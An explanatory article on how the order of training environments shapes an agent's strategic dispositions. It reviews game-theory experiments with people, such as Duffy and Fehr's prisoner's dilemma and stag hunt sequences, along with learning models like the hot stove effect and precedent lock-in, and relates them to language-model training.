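# How the order of training environments shapes an agent's strategic dispositions

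## What does it mean for the order of environments to shape a disposition?

Agents usually learn in more than one setting, and what they learn in one can affect how they act in the next. Experimental economists have studied this since at least the 1990s by having people play several games in a row, and machine learning researchers now study it with language models. An environment is a game or task with fixed rules, payoffs and partners. A curriculum is the sequence of environments an agent gets, together with the amount of each. A strategic disposition is a tendency to cooperate, defect, trust or retaliate that appears across different games and partners. An order effect is a difference in final behaviour between agents that got the same environments in the same amounts but in a different order.

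Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the same two games in opposite orders. In one game, betraying a cooperative partner earns more reward than cooperating, and in the other it doesn't. If the copy that starts with the betrayal game becomes distrustful and the other becomes trusting, then the difference must come from the order, unless it arose by chance.

*Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2017) reports what looks like an effect of order among students at the University of Pittsburgh. One group of ten started with a game that rewards betrayal and cooperated in 4% of their choices. When the payoffs changed to those of a friendlier game, they still cooperated in only 9%. Another group of ten started with the friendlier game and cooperated in 97% of their choices.

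But the order probably did not cause the difference between these two groups. In the first group, only one student in ten cooperated in the very first round, before anyone had any experience of the games, so the group may have contained unusually wary people. Three other groups played the same games in the same order and cooperated in 78% to 91% of choices in the friendlier game. One group that started with the friendlier game cooperated in only 24%. On average, Duffy and Fehr found no order effect. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because, unlike people, they can be copied. A researcher can start two training runs from the same checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training.

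### The games

Duffy and Fehr built both games from one table of payoffs. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 20, 20 | 0, T |
| **Defect** | T, 0 | 10, 10 |

Only T, the "temptation" payoff for defecting against a cooperator, changes between the games. With T = 25, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 25 instead of 20 if the other player cooperates, and 10 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better either way, yet two defectors get 10 each when they could have had 20 each by both cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

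With T = 15, the table is a stag hunt. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 20 and defecting earns 15. Against a defector, defecting is still better (10 instead of 0).

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both defect. The stag hunt has two in which each player sticks to a definite action, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. A player's better choice depends on how likely they think the other is to cooperate. If that probability is p, cooperating earns 20p on average and defecting earns 15p + 10(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 2/3.

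This helps explain the two Pittsburgh groups. Duffy and Fehr asked the students how many of the others they expected to cooperate. At the start of the stag hunt, the group that had come from the prisoner's dilemma expected 37% on average, and the group that began with the stag hunt expected 79%. Those averages lie on opposite sides of 2/3, so each group was roughly making the better choice given what it expected. Earlier experience can matter here because the payoffs alone do not determine which choice is better.

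### When repetition can sustain cooperation

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more, whatever they expect their partner to do. When the game repeats, cooperating can earn more, depending on what they expect. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and after each round the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose both play a strategy called Grim, which is to cooperate until either player defects, then defect forever. R is the payoff from mutual cooperation (20 here), and P is the payoff from mutual defection (10 here).

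A player who keeps cooperating expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once, and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold is 5/15, or 1/3, for T = 25, and rises to 1/2 for a more tempting T of 30. Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available, so below the threshold no milder threat will sustain mutual cooperation either.

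Above the threshold, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, and people often settle into defection. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. A stricter condition requires that Grim still beat constant defection for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to be following either strategy. For T = 25, this raises the required δ from 1/3 to 0.6. When the stricter condition was met, 56% cooperated in the opening round and 44% still defected.

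The formula assumes a fixed pair. Duffy and Fehr's students rolled a die after each round and continued unless it came up six, so δ was 5/6. But they got a new anonymous partner from their group of ten every round. Cooperation can then last only if one defection would set off others until the whole group defects. Duffy and Fehr show that this threat is strong enough in principle to sustain cooperation with their payoffs. In practice, average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stayed between 5% and 12%, whichever game came first.

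Three more games appear often in this research. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally among the group. In Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue*, the pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and four players share it, so each unit a player puts in returns only 0.4 to that player. In their trust game, one player decides whether to give 50 units to another, the sum triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. In a weak-link (or minimum-effort) game, each player chooses a level of effort, giving up more for a higher level, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level anyone chose. Any level that all players share is an equilibrium, so a group can get stuck at a poor one.

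### What experience can change

Suppose an agent defects more often in a new game after playing the prisoner's dilemma. A change in one game caused by experience of another is called a spillover, and it could come from a change in the agent's beliefs, preferences or habits of reasoning. The agent may now expect less cooperation from others. It may care less about what others receive, or feel less bound to be fair. Or it may have picked up a rule of thumb that it applies without working out the new game. These changes should affect later behavior differently. A pessimistic belief ought to fade once new partners turn out to cooperate, while a selfish preference could persist even when the agent knows its partners are cooperative. A habit ought to weaken when the agent stops to think about the game.

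Peysakhovich and Rand tried to measure all of these. Their participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under one of two sets of rules. In one, δ was 7/8, above the threshold of 1/4 given by the formula above, so cooperation could be an equilibrium. In the other, δ was 1/8, below the threshold of 2/5, so it could not. Everyone then played the same one-shot games. To measure beliefs, the researchers asked first movers in the trust game how much they expected to get back. To measure preferences, they used the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient makes no move that the divider could form expectations about.

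A dictator might still give less after concluding that people in the experiment are selfish and don't deserve much. To make this less likely, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an extra experiment in which the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games. For habits, they used three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, as a rough measure of whether a person overrides first impulses. They found signs of change on every measure. The evidence on habits is probably the least direct, because people who do well on such puzzles differ from others in more than their tendency to override impulses.

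In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) separate beliefs from preferences within a single public goods game. They record what each player expects the others to contribute and how much that player would contribute in response to different contributions by others. They take both measurements before the main experiment, afterwards with the same partners, and once more with strangers.

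Measuring behavior with strangers helps distinguish a disposition from a precedent, which is a past outcome that leads a group's members to expect the same outcome again. Members may not carry that expectation into a new group. The Pittsburgh students stayed in the same group of ten throughout, so even if the prisoner's dilemma did cause that one group's low cooperation in the stag hunt, it could have done so by setting a precedent among those ten people rather than by shaping their dispositions.

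The last round of a repeated game can partly show why a language model cooperates, because keeping the partner friendly no longer brings any benefit. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's frontier models mostly kept cooperating in the final round, where people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. The paper attributes this to a value that training instilled, but a habit of cooperating would produce the same behavior, so final-round play alone cannot distinguish a preference from a habit.

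### Where a language model keeps its experience

A language model can hold past experience in its prompt or in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An in-context history is a record of past play in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning is further training that changes them. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes the states a model computes from its context as usually short-term, while changes to weights can survive across sessions. A researcher can undo an in-context history by deleting the text, but has to go back to an earlier checkpoint to undo fine-tuning.

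Prompt content can be long-lived in practice, because many agents keep written notes outside the model and load them into later prompts. These notes can last as long as the file that stores them, but the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out that they are easy to inspect and edit.

The same history can affect a model differently depending on whether the model reads it in the prompt or trains on it. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models 50 examples that defined invented words. With the examples in the prompt, all four models recalled the facts perfectly. After up to 20 training steps on the same examples, but without them in the prompt, they recalled at most 5%. On a harder task that combined a comparison with arithmetic, every model did best when it had trained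 on the examples and also had them in the prompt. These tasks were word and number puzzles, so the results provide little direct evidence about trust. But they are a reason not to assume that a model with a hundred betrayals described in its prompt will act like a model trained on them.

Both kinds of learning can also happen at the same time. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent adapted to its partner during a game using the record of play so far, and training updated its weights between games.

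### Three study designs

Most spillover studies, including Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, use a prior-exposure design, in which participants get different first environments and then all face the same second one. *How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers* (Galizzi and Whitmarsh, 2019) describes a consensus approach with the same structure, which randomly assigns people to a treatment or control group and then follows their later behaviour. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin, 2024) sorts earlier experiments into three types, all of which vary what comes first without reversing the sequence.

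Comparing groups with different prior exposure can show that experience carries over, but it cannot isolate the effect of order, because the groups differ in what they experienced as well as when. If people give more to strangers after meeting cooperative partners, meeting the same number of cooperative partners at another point in the sequence might have had the same effect.

An order-reversal design gives some participants environment A and then B, and others B and then A. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial and have worked out many of its problems. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, define a carryover effect as the lingering effect of the treatment in the immediately preceding period. They warn that carryover and period effects can both be hard to separate from the effect of the treatment itself. A period effect occurs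 when, for example, patients improve over time whatever they take. Similarly, players in a game experiment may be more practised or more bored in the second game than in the first. Carryover can also differ between treatments. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a drug whose effect can linger into the placebo period, while the placebo has little effect to carry into the drug period.

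Reversing the order of environments does not guarantee that agents get equal amounts of each, either. Duffy and Fehr's sessions had three stages, so some groups played dilemma, stag hunt, dilemma while others played stag hunt, dilemma, stag hunt. The first groups typically spent about two thirds of their rounds in the dilemma, and the others about one third. Die rolls also made stage lengths vary from 10 to 47 rounds. A difference in final behaviour could therefore come from exposure, the amount of each environment an agent has met, rather than from order.

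An exposure-matched design fixes how much of each game an agent plays and varies only the timing. One agent might play 60 rounds of the dilemma followed by 60 of the stag hunt, a second might play them in reverse, and a third might switch every ten rounds. All three then need to play the same probe game, which is used only to measure a disposition, not to train it. Without a probe game, the first agent's last rounds would be in the stag hunt and the second's in the dilemma, so comparing them would mostly measure the difference in payoffs. An agent that simply averaged all its experience would act the same way in the probe game under all three schedules. Experiments of this kind are rare, though *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) compares a planned sequence of games with the same games in random order.

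## Why would order matter, and not only the amount of each environment?

An agent that counts every outcome equally ends with the same belief whatever order the outcomes came in. Suppose the agent repeatedly decides whether to trust a partner, and wants to estimate p, the chance that a partner will honour its trust. It starts out thinking that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a belief that statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Each time a partner honours its trust, the agent adds one to the first number, and after each betrayal it adds one to the second. After h honoured rounds and b betrayals its belief is Beta(1 + h, 1 + b), and its estimate of p is the mean of that distribution:

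(1 + h)/(2 + h + b).

This formula depends only on the totals. For any given p, a sequence's probability is a product of h factors of p and b factors of 1 − p, and their order doesn't change the product. Ten betrayals followed by ten honoured rounds therefore lead to Beta(11,11) and an estimate of 1/2, as do ten honoured rounds followed by ten betrayals.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to see every outcome, give old outcomes as much weight as new ones, and have no influence on how its partners behave. If any of these fails, two agents can get the same environments in the same amounts and still end up different.

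### Agents that learn only from their own choices

Suppose the agent gains 3 if it trusts the partner and the partner honours that trust, loses 2 if the partner betrays it, and gets 0 if it declines to trust. If the partner honours trust with probability p, trusting yields 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, which is at least as good as declining when p is at least 0.4. The agent trusts whenever its estimate of p is at least 0.4. When it declines, it doesn't find out what the partner would have done, so its estimate stays the same.

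The agent plays ten rounds with reliable partners, who honour trust 80% of the time, and ten with unreliable partners, who honour it 20% of the time. It doesn't know there are two kinds, so it forms one estimate for all partners, much as people do in economists' models of analogy-based expectations.

If the unreliable partners come first, the agent trusts in the first round, because its estimate is 1/2, and has an 80% chance of being betrayed. A betrayal lowers its estimate to 1/3, the mean of Beta(1,2), which is below 0.4, so it stops trusting. It then sees no more outcomes, so it never trusts again, even after the reliable partners arrive. Agents that aren't betrayed in the first round usually stop a little later. Summing over all possible sequences, 97% of agents have stopped by the end of the ten unreliable rounds.

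If the reliable partners come first, a typical agent sees eight honoured rounds and two betrayals and reaches Beta(9,3), an estimate of 0.75. It then trusts throughout the unreliable phase, because even ten betrayals in a row would only lower its estimate to 0.41, at Beta(9,13). But 20% of the agents in this order are betrayed in the first round and stop trusting at once, although most of the nine remaining reliable partners would have honoured their trust. After all twenty rounds, about 74% of the agents that started with reliable partners are still trusting, compared with about 3% of those that started with unreliable ones. An observer who saw all twenty outcomes would typically reach Beta(11,11) in either order.

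Early experience dominates, and it can reduce an agent's payoff whether it is good or bad. An agent that trusts in all twenty rounds earns 2 per round from reliable partners and loses 1 per round to unreliable ones, for an average total of 10. An agent that stops trusting after a single betrayal finishes with −2. But an agent with a good start keeps losing to unreliable partners for ten rounds, because its favourable early evidence makes it slow to stop trusting.

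The size of the effect depends on how firm the starting belief is. An agent that starts from Beta(2,2) has the same estimate of 1/2, but one betrayal lowers the estimate to exactly 0.4, so the agent tries once more. Two betrayals in a row stop 64% of such agents if they start with unreliable partners, and 4% if they start with reliable ones. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of trust and betrayal, so a single betrayal may hardly change its estimate.

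Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat. The cat sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too, as Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. An agent that underestimates an option avoids it, so it doesn't discover its mistake as it would if it had overestimated the option and tried it again. Denrell and March used this to explain why people and organizations avoid risky and unfamiliar options, without assuming that they dislike risk or change. Similarly, an agent could refuse to trust anyone for the rest of its life without caring any less about its partners.

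An agent can form a biased estimate of an option even if it doesn't avoid that option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something with a true average of zero twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6, because ten further results dilute it, whereas an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3. When results have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of many learners' final averages is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average. Denrell proves that even ideal Bayesian learners, who take into account how few results lie behind a bad impression, mostly end up too pessimistic, although their beliefs are right on average. In simulations, 53% or 58% of these learners were too pessimistic, depending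 on how noisy the results were.

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether missing feedback keeps people distrustful. Participants watched 56 short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one with money. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, a participant could keep €7.50 or give it to the person in the video, who then had €30 to keep or share. Trusting therefore paid if more than half of the people would share equally. The 120 participants guessed that 52% would, but the real figure was 80%.

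One group of participants found out what each person had done, whether or not they had trusted that person. A second group found out only after trusting, and a third got no feedback. With full feedback, the average estimate rose to 71%, and participants handed over the money 70% of the time. The other two groups did not learn that they had been too pessimistic. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues later wrote in *Trust as a personal resource* that full feedback made the bias vanish, but 71% is still well short of 80%.

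These results only partly fit the hot stove effect. Someone who trusted twenty of the people would have seen about sixteen of them share the money, which ought to be enough to correct the pessimism of an agent that counts outcomes. Perhaps participants credited these outcomes to their own skill at picking honest faces and didn't change their view of people in general. Fetchenhauer and Dunning also didn't vary the order of good and bad partners, so they showed that selective feedback can preserve pessimism, but not that a bad start creates it.

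A simpler task gives better evidence on bad starts. In *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein analysed the choices of 200 students who repeatedly pressed one of two buttons, in blocks of 100 presses. The safe button paid a fixed amount. The risky one paid either a high or a low amount at random, averaging about the same as the safe one, and students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. If the first risky press paid the low amount, they chose the risky button 31% of the time afterwards, and 47% if it paid the high amount. A difference remained at the hundredth press, although chance alone had decided which payoff came first.

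According to the overview *Hot Stove Effect*, friends and bosses can break the pattern by getting people to do things they would otherwise have avoided. A researcher who fixes a language model's curriculum similarly decides which environments the model encounters. But within each game, a model in reinforcement learning still picks its own moves and gets rewards only for those.

How much the model misses this way depends on the game. In a trust game, a model that keeps its money learns nothing about its partner. In a prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, it sees the partner's move even when it defects, and misses only how the partner would have responded to cooperation in later rounds. A model that reads or trains on transcripts of other agents' games is in the observer's position, so this source of order effects should disappear.

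Random exploration also helps. Suppose an agent is stuck at an estimate of 1/3 but trusts at random in one round out of ten. It has a 65% chance of trusting at least one of its ten reliable partners, and a single honoured round would bring its estimate back to 1/2.

### Agents that forget

Many learning rules give recent outcomes more weight. Shteingart and colleagues modelled their students with a standard one, in which each outcome moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards itself:

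new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

In the trust example, the outcome is 1 if the partner honours trust and 0 if they betray it. If the learning rate α is 0.2, each new round multiplies the weight of everything before it by 0.8. After twenty rounds, the last ten outcomes carry about 90% of the total weight on all twenty ((1 − 0.8¹⁰)/(1 − 0.8²⁰)).

An observer who sees every outcome but forgets at this rate would end with an estimate of about 0.26 if the unreliable partners came last, and about 0.74 if the reliable ones did. It would therefore refuse to trust after a good start and a bad finish, which is the opposite of what happens to the agent that learns only from its own choices. Late experience dominates only briefly, since ten more rounds in any new environment would cut the weight of all earlier experience to about 11%.

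Forgetting isn't necessarily a mistake. The counting agent assumes that p never changes, but in this example p changes halfway through. An agent that expects its partners to change has good reason to rely on recent rounds.

Under the rule above, however, an agent forgets old outcomes only when new ones come in. Its estimate for an option stays fixed until it tries that option again, so forgetting alone won't lead an agent that has stopped trusting to start again. Denrell proves that learners who discount old outcomes in this way still have a negative bias if they sample more after good results.

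In the trust example, most agents end up distrustful in both orders if they forget in this way and learn only from their own choices. Those that start with unreliable partners usually stop trusting after two or three rounds. Those that start with reliable partners typically have an estimate of about 0.77 when the unreliable ones arrive, and three betrayals in a row lower it to below 0.4. A researcher comparing the two orders would find little difference, and might wrongly conclude that earlier experience hadn't mattered.

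Memories that fade with time can instead lead an agent to try again. Suppose the counting agent stops trusting after one betrayal, and the weight of that betrayal then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 every round, whether or not the agent trusts anyone. After four rounds it counts as only 0.41 of a betrayal. The estimate has risen to 1/2.41, or about 0.415, and the agent tries again. Denrell and March likewise found that less reliable recall makes learners more willing to take up risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

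People don't seem to follow any of these rules exactly. Shteingart and colleagues could not explain the lasting effect of the first payoff by avoidance and slow learning alone. Their model fitted the students' choices only when the first payoff completely replaced the starting estimate. In the trust example, one betrayal would then lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0, whereas the ordinary rule would lower it to 0.4.

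Early outcomes can also count for more even when people see every outcome. In nine studies, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock had 569 participants open boxes of objects. The boxes had the same total value but differed in when the valuable objects appeared. Asked soon afterwards, participants strongly preferred the boxes with the valuable objects at the beginning. Avoidance can't explain this because participants saw all the objects, and forgetting the earlier objects would have produced the opposite preference.

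On the other hand, people can get over a bad first impression. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, one partner in a repeated trust game went from returning a lot of money to a medium amount, while another went from returning little to a medium amount. Participants began to invest more in the partner who improved, but didn't invest less in the one who got worse. The hot stove effect would suggest the opposite, that good impressions are easier to correct than bad ones. Distrust may be fairly easy to undo as long as people keep seeing what their partner does.

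Experience can also change trust without providing any evidence. *Determinants of trust* describes an experiment in which participants had a good or bad experience with another person. Before deciding whether to trust someone new, they learned how many people in the experiment had been generous and how many had been selfish, so their own encounter gave them no further information about people in general. They were still much more willing to trust after a good experience than after a bad one. This difference did not appear in an otherwise identical control condition without the social element.

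### Partners who respond

So far, the partners have behaved the same way whatever the agent did. When the partners are learning too, an agent that expects them to defect can cause them to do so.

In the stag hunt versions of Duffy and Fehr's game, T is below 20. Cooperating is better when the chance that the other player cooperates is above

10/(30 − T).

This gives the earlier threshold of 2/3 when T is 15, and a lower one of 1/2 when T is 10.

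Suppose everyone in a large group expects the last round's level of cooperation to continue, and 60% happen to cooperate in the opening round. If T is 10, 60% is above the threshold, so everyone cooperates from then on. When T later rises to 15, they expect full cooperation and keep cooperating. If another group with the same 60% start plays the game with T = 15 first, 60% is below the threshold, so everyone switches to defecting. When T later falls to 10, they expect no cooperation and keep defecting. Both groups can play the same number of rounds of each game, yet the first ends up cooperating in both games and the second ends up defecting in both.

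This is lock-in, where whatever the group settles on first lasts and extra rounds only reinforce it. The defectors here correctly expect each other to defect, unlike the agent that wrongly distrusts reliable partners, so showing them every outcome won't change their behavior. Forgetting old rounds won't either, because recent rounds look the same. Defection ends only if enough players switch at the same time, which in the game with T = 10 means more than half the group.

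Real groups can behave this way within a single game. Duffy and Fehr describe an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which players repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned more the closer they were to the group's median. The median in later rounds was the same as in the first. In Duffy and Fehr's own experiment, students' expectations depended largely on how inclined they were to cooperate at the start and how often they met cooperators in the early rounds.

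But in that experiment, lock-in seldom lasted when the game switched between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Lock-in was easier to maintain in the imaginary groups above because both of their games were stag hunts.

Trust between two people might become locked in too. If two players each copy the other's last move, a strategy called tit for tat, they cooperate forever if both start by cooperating and defect forever if both start by defecting. Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest that people often feel obliged to repay trust, and see less reason to be trustworthy when nobody trusts them. They cite a four-year study of nearly 20,000 Americans in which cynicism and disrespectful treatment by others each led to more of the other. The study was not an experiment, so something else, such as a hostile workplace, could have contributed to both.

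Whether this kind of lock-in can happen to a language model depends on its training partners. It can't happen with a scripted partner that ignores the model's moves. But when a model trains against copies of itself, its partners change whenever it does, so an early run of defection could make cooperation less rewarding for the rest of training. A researcher could test for this by moving the model to new partners who cooperate. If it defected only because it expected its old partners to defect, it should start cooperating once it sees that the new ones behave differently. If it has stopped trusting because of the hot stove effect, cooperative partners won't be enough, and the researcher will have to show it how they behave or make it risk trusting them.

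## When does one game set a precedent for the next among people?

People who play the same coordination game repeatedly tend to stay where they first settle. The median experiments mentioned above come from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991). Under one of their payoff tables, players earned almost twice as much when everyone chose 7 as when everyone chose 1, but groups that began with a lower median didn't move up. Van Huyck and colleagues concluded that the "historical accident of the initial median" had determined the outcome.

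But the first median may not have been an accident. Cautious people would choose safe numbers in the first round and keep choosing them later, even if everyone ignored the past. Al-Ubaydli (2011), in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, separated the two explanations by letting computers set the precedent. The 99 participants, recruited at George Mason University, chose between a safe action that always paid $3 and a risky one that paid $5 if most of the group also took it and $1 otherwise. They played two rounds in groups of seven, then one more in groups of three.

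In some sessions, all seven players were human. Six of the resulting groups of three had a history of risky play (a good precedent) and six had a history of safe play (a bad one), and all twelve repeated what they had done before. Taken at face value, a good precedent raised the chance of a good outcome by 100 percentage points. In the other sessions, four of the seven players were computers that kept repeating one randomly chosen action, which fixed the median, and the participants knew this. After the computers left, all nine groups with a good precedent kept choosing the risky action, but seven of the ten with a bad precedent switched to it. The effect of precedent in these sessions was 30 percentage points (p = 0.08).

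Part of the gap probably reflects differences between the players, since Al-Ubaydli found in a separate lottery test that participants who had opened with the safe action were more risk-averse. But the estimate of 30 points could understate the effect of an ordinary precedent, because players learn less from one set by computers. Players who produce a safe median themselves each learn that several of the others are cautious. They don't learn this when computers impose the median, and they have good reason to expect a change once the computers leave. Moving away from the safe outcome was also fairly easy in the last round, because a player who took the risky action needed only one of the two others to do the same.

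Even a precedent that persists within one game may not carry over to another. Van Huyck and colleagues also moved groups from one version of the median game to another and found little sign of transfer, according to *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017).

### From a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma

Knez and Camerer (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, found a much larger effect between two different games. Pairs of students first played five rounds of a weak-link game, choosing numbers from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if both chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while the other chose 1 earned $0.10. The same pairs then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, again choosing numbers from 1 to 7. Each step up cost the player 10 cents and gave the partner 20 cents,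 so two players who chose 7 earned $2.10 each, and two who chose 1 earned $1.50 each. A player who chose 1 against a partner's 7 earned $2.70.

All 24 students in this treatment chose 7 from the second round of the weak-link game onwards. When the prisoner's dilemma began, 17 of them (71%) chose 7 again. A control group of 20 students played the prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. Three (15%) chose 7 at the start of the first dilemma, and six (30%) did so at the start of the second. Every pair in the main treatment succeeded in the first game, so the result doesn't come from comparing successful pairs with unsuccessful ones, the problem Al-Ubaydli identified in earlier work.

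The students also guessed their partner's choice and earned 10 cents if they were correct. At the start of the dilemma that followed the weak-link game, 20 of the 24 expected their partner to choose 7, compared with 10 of 20 in the control group's second dilemma. Knez and Camerer take this as evidence of a shared expectation, since players who were only repeating an old number wouldn't need to expect their partner to do the same. The effect shrank over the game. In the fifth and last round, nine of the 24 students still chose 7, compared with two of the 20 in the control group.

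Knez and Camerer then kept only actions 1, 4 and 7 of the dilemma and renumbered them 1, 2 and 3, leaving the weak-link game unchanged. After this change, 50% of the students who had played the weak-link game first opened the dilemma with the most cooperative action, compared with 42% of those playing the dilemma for a second time. The difference was not statistically significant. Knez and Camerer concluded that the precedent carries over mainly when the two games look alike on the surface.

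Labels may well matter, but this experiment doesn't show that a precedent disappears without them. The control students for the relabelled dilemma came from Caltech, while everyone else in the two-player experiment came from the University of Chicago, so the higher baseline of 42% may reflect the school. Two of the eleven pairs in the relabelled treatment hadn't settled on 7 by the end of the weak-link game, so they had no precedent of success to carry over. The direct comparison between the two sets of labels is 17 of 24 students against 11 of 22, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

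A second experiment used groups of three, which find the weak-link game much harder than pairs do. Only one of seven such groups got all its members to choose 7. To increase the number of successful groups, Knez and Camerer let four pairs play first and then added a third student to each, who saw the pair's record. All four enlarged groups chose 7 in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma that followed, 11 of the 15 students from successful groups opened with 7, compared with 4 of the 18 from unsuccessful ones. But 12 of those 15 came from the enlarged groups, which had played for longer and had begun as pairs. The other seven groups succeeded or failed through their own play, so Al-Ubaydli's objection applies to them.

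The same objection applies to *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001), in which people played stag hunts and then one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In an earlier version of this work that Knez and Camerer cite, people who had reached the efficient outcome in all eight of their stag hunts cooperated 65% of the time in the dilemma, compared with 16% for those who had never reached it. The people who always reached it were presumably more cooperative to begin with, or had met more cooperative partners.

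Myung (2013) offers some evidence that personality doesn't explain all of this. People whose groups had coordinated well cooperated more in a later one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and this depended on the group's success rather than the individual's own earlier choices. Cautious people in successful groups apparently adopted the group's expectations.

### From one coordination game to another

When people switch between two coordination games, an old precedent doesn't have to compete with the temptation to defect, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Behavioral spillovers in coordination games*, Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2012) used a median game, where pay depends on the group's median effort, and a minimum game (also called the weak-link game). Groups that had coordinated on the best outcome in the median game did better in a minimum game afterwards. The benefit was weaker but still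 present when the group's members changed. Cason and colleagues found no such spillover when people played both games at the same time, and poor results in the minimum game did not harm later play in the median game.

Some arithmetic suggests why success might carry over here when failure doesn't. Cooper and Van Huyck consider a player in a group of eight who believes that each of the other seven will independently choose the highest number with probability 0.8. The chance that all seven choose it, as a minimum game requires, is 0.8⁷, or 21%. The chance that at least four choose it, which is enough to make it their median, is 97%. A player who understands this can see a group fail at a minimum game and still expect the same people to succeed at a median game.

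In the other direction, a small gain in confidence can have a large effect. If success in the median game raises each player's probability of choosing the highest number from 0.8 to 0.98, the chance that all seven players choose it rises from 21% to 87%.

Other experiments have moved groups from easier to harder coordination games. Devetag (2005) began with a critical-mass game, where an ambitious choice pays off once enough players make it, and then switched to a minimum game with seven effort levels. According to Duffy and Fehr, the efficient precedent carried over in most cases. Cooper and Van Huyck describe how Brandts and Cooper (2006) temporarily raised the rewards for coordinating in a minimum game. When the original payoffs returned, effort didn't fall back to the minimum. Weber started with pairs, who usually coordinate well, and added players one at a time. When he added them slowly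 enough, groups of twelve played much more efficiently than groups that began large.

These games were all similar, so players could have succeeded by repeating an action rather than learning anything general. Cooper and Van Huyck tried to rule this out. Their project began in the late 1990s with a $5 bet about whether groups that had learned to play stag hunts efficiently would go on to play a minimum game efficiently. Cooper bet that they wouldn't, and won. Both groups they tested coordinated well in the stag hunts but quickly fell to the safe outcome in an eight-player minimum game.

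They later designed a more forgiving test. Twelve groups of eight students played 75 stag hunts in which the payoffs changed from round to round and the efficient action switched position at random. They then played 14 games in which each student chose a number from 1 to 7 and tried to match the k-th lowest number chosen by the other seven, with k changing every round. With k = 1 the game is close to a minimum game, and with k = 4 it is close to a median game. Fourteen other groups played only the number games.

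Students who had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers. The difference appeared mostly at low values of k, where coordination is hardest, and almost disappeared at k = 7. The actions in one game had no obvious counterpart in the other, so Cooper and Van Huyck suggest that students had learned a general principle of aiming for the outcome that is best for everyone. Groups that played the stag hunts more efficiently also chose higher numbers later (p = 0.06 after correcting for the small number of groups). How a student played the first stag hunt did not predict their later choices, which again counts against the idea that some groups contained bolder people.

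### The same two games in both orders

Most of these studies move people in only one direction, usually from an easy game to a hard one. Duffy and Fehr tested both directions, with 140 students in 14 groups of ten. Eight groups played the prisoner's dilemma with T = 25 and the stag hunt with T = 15. The other six played games further apart, a dilemma with T = 30 and a stag hunt with T = 10. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices in each stage.

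| Order of games | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
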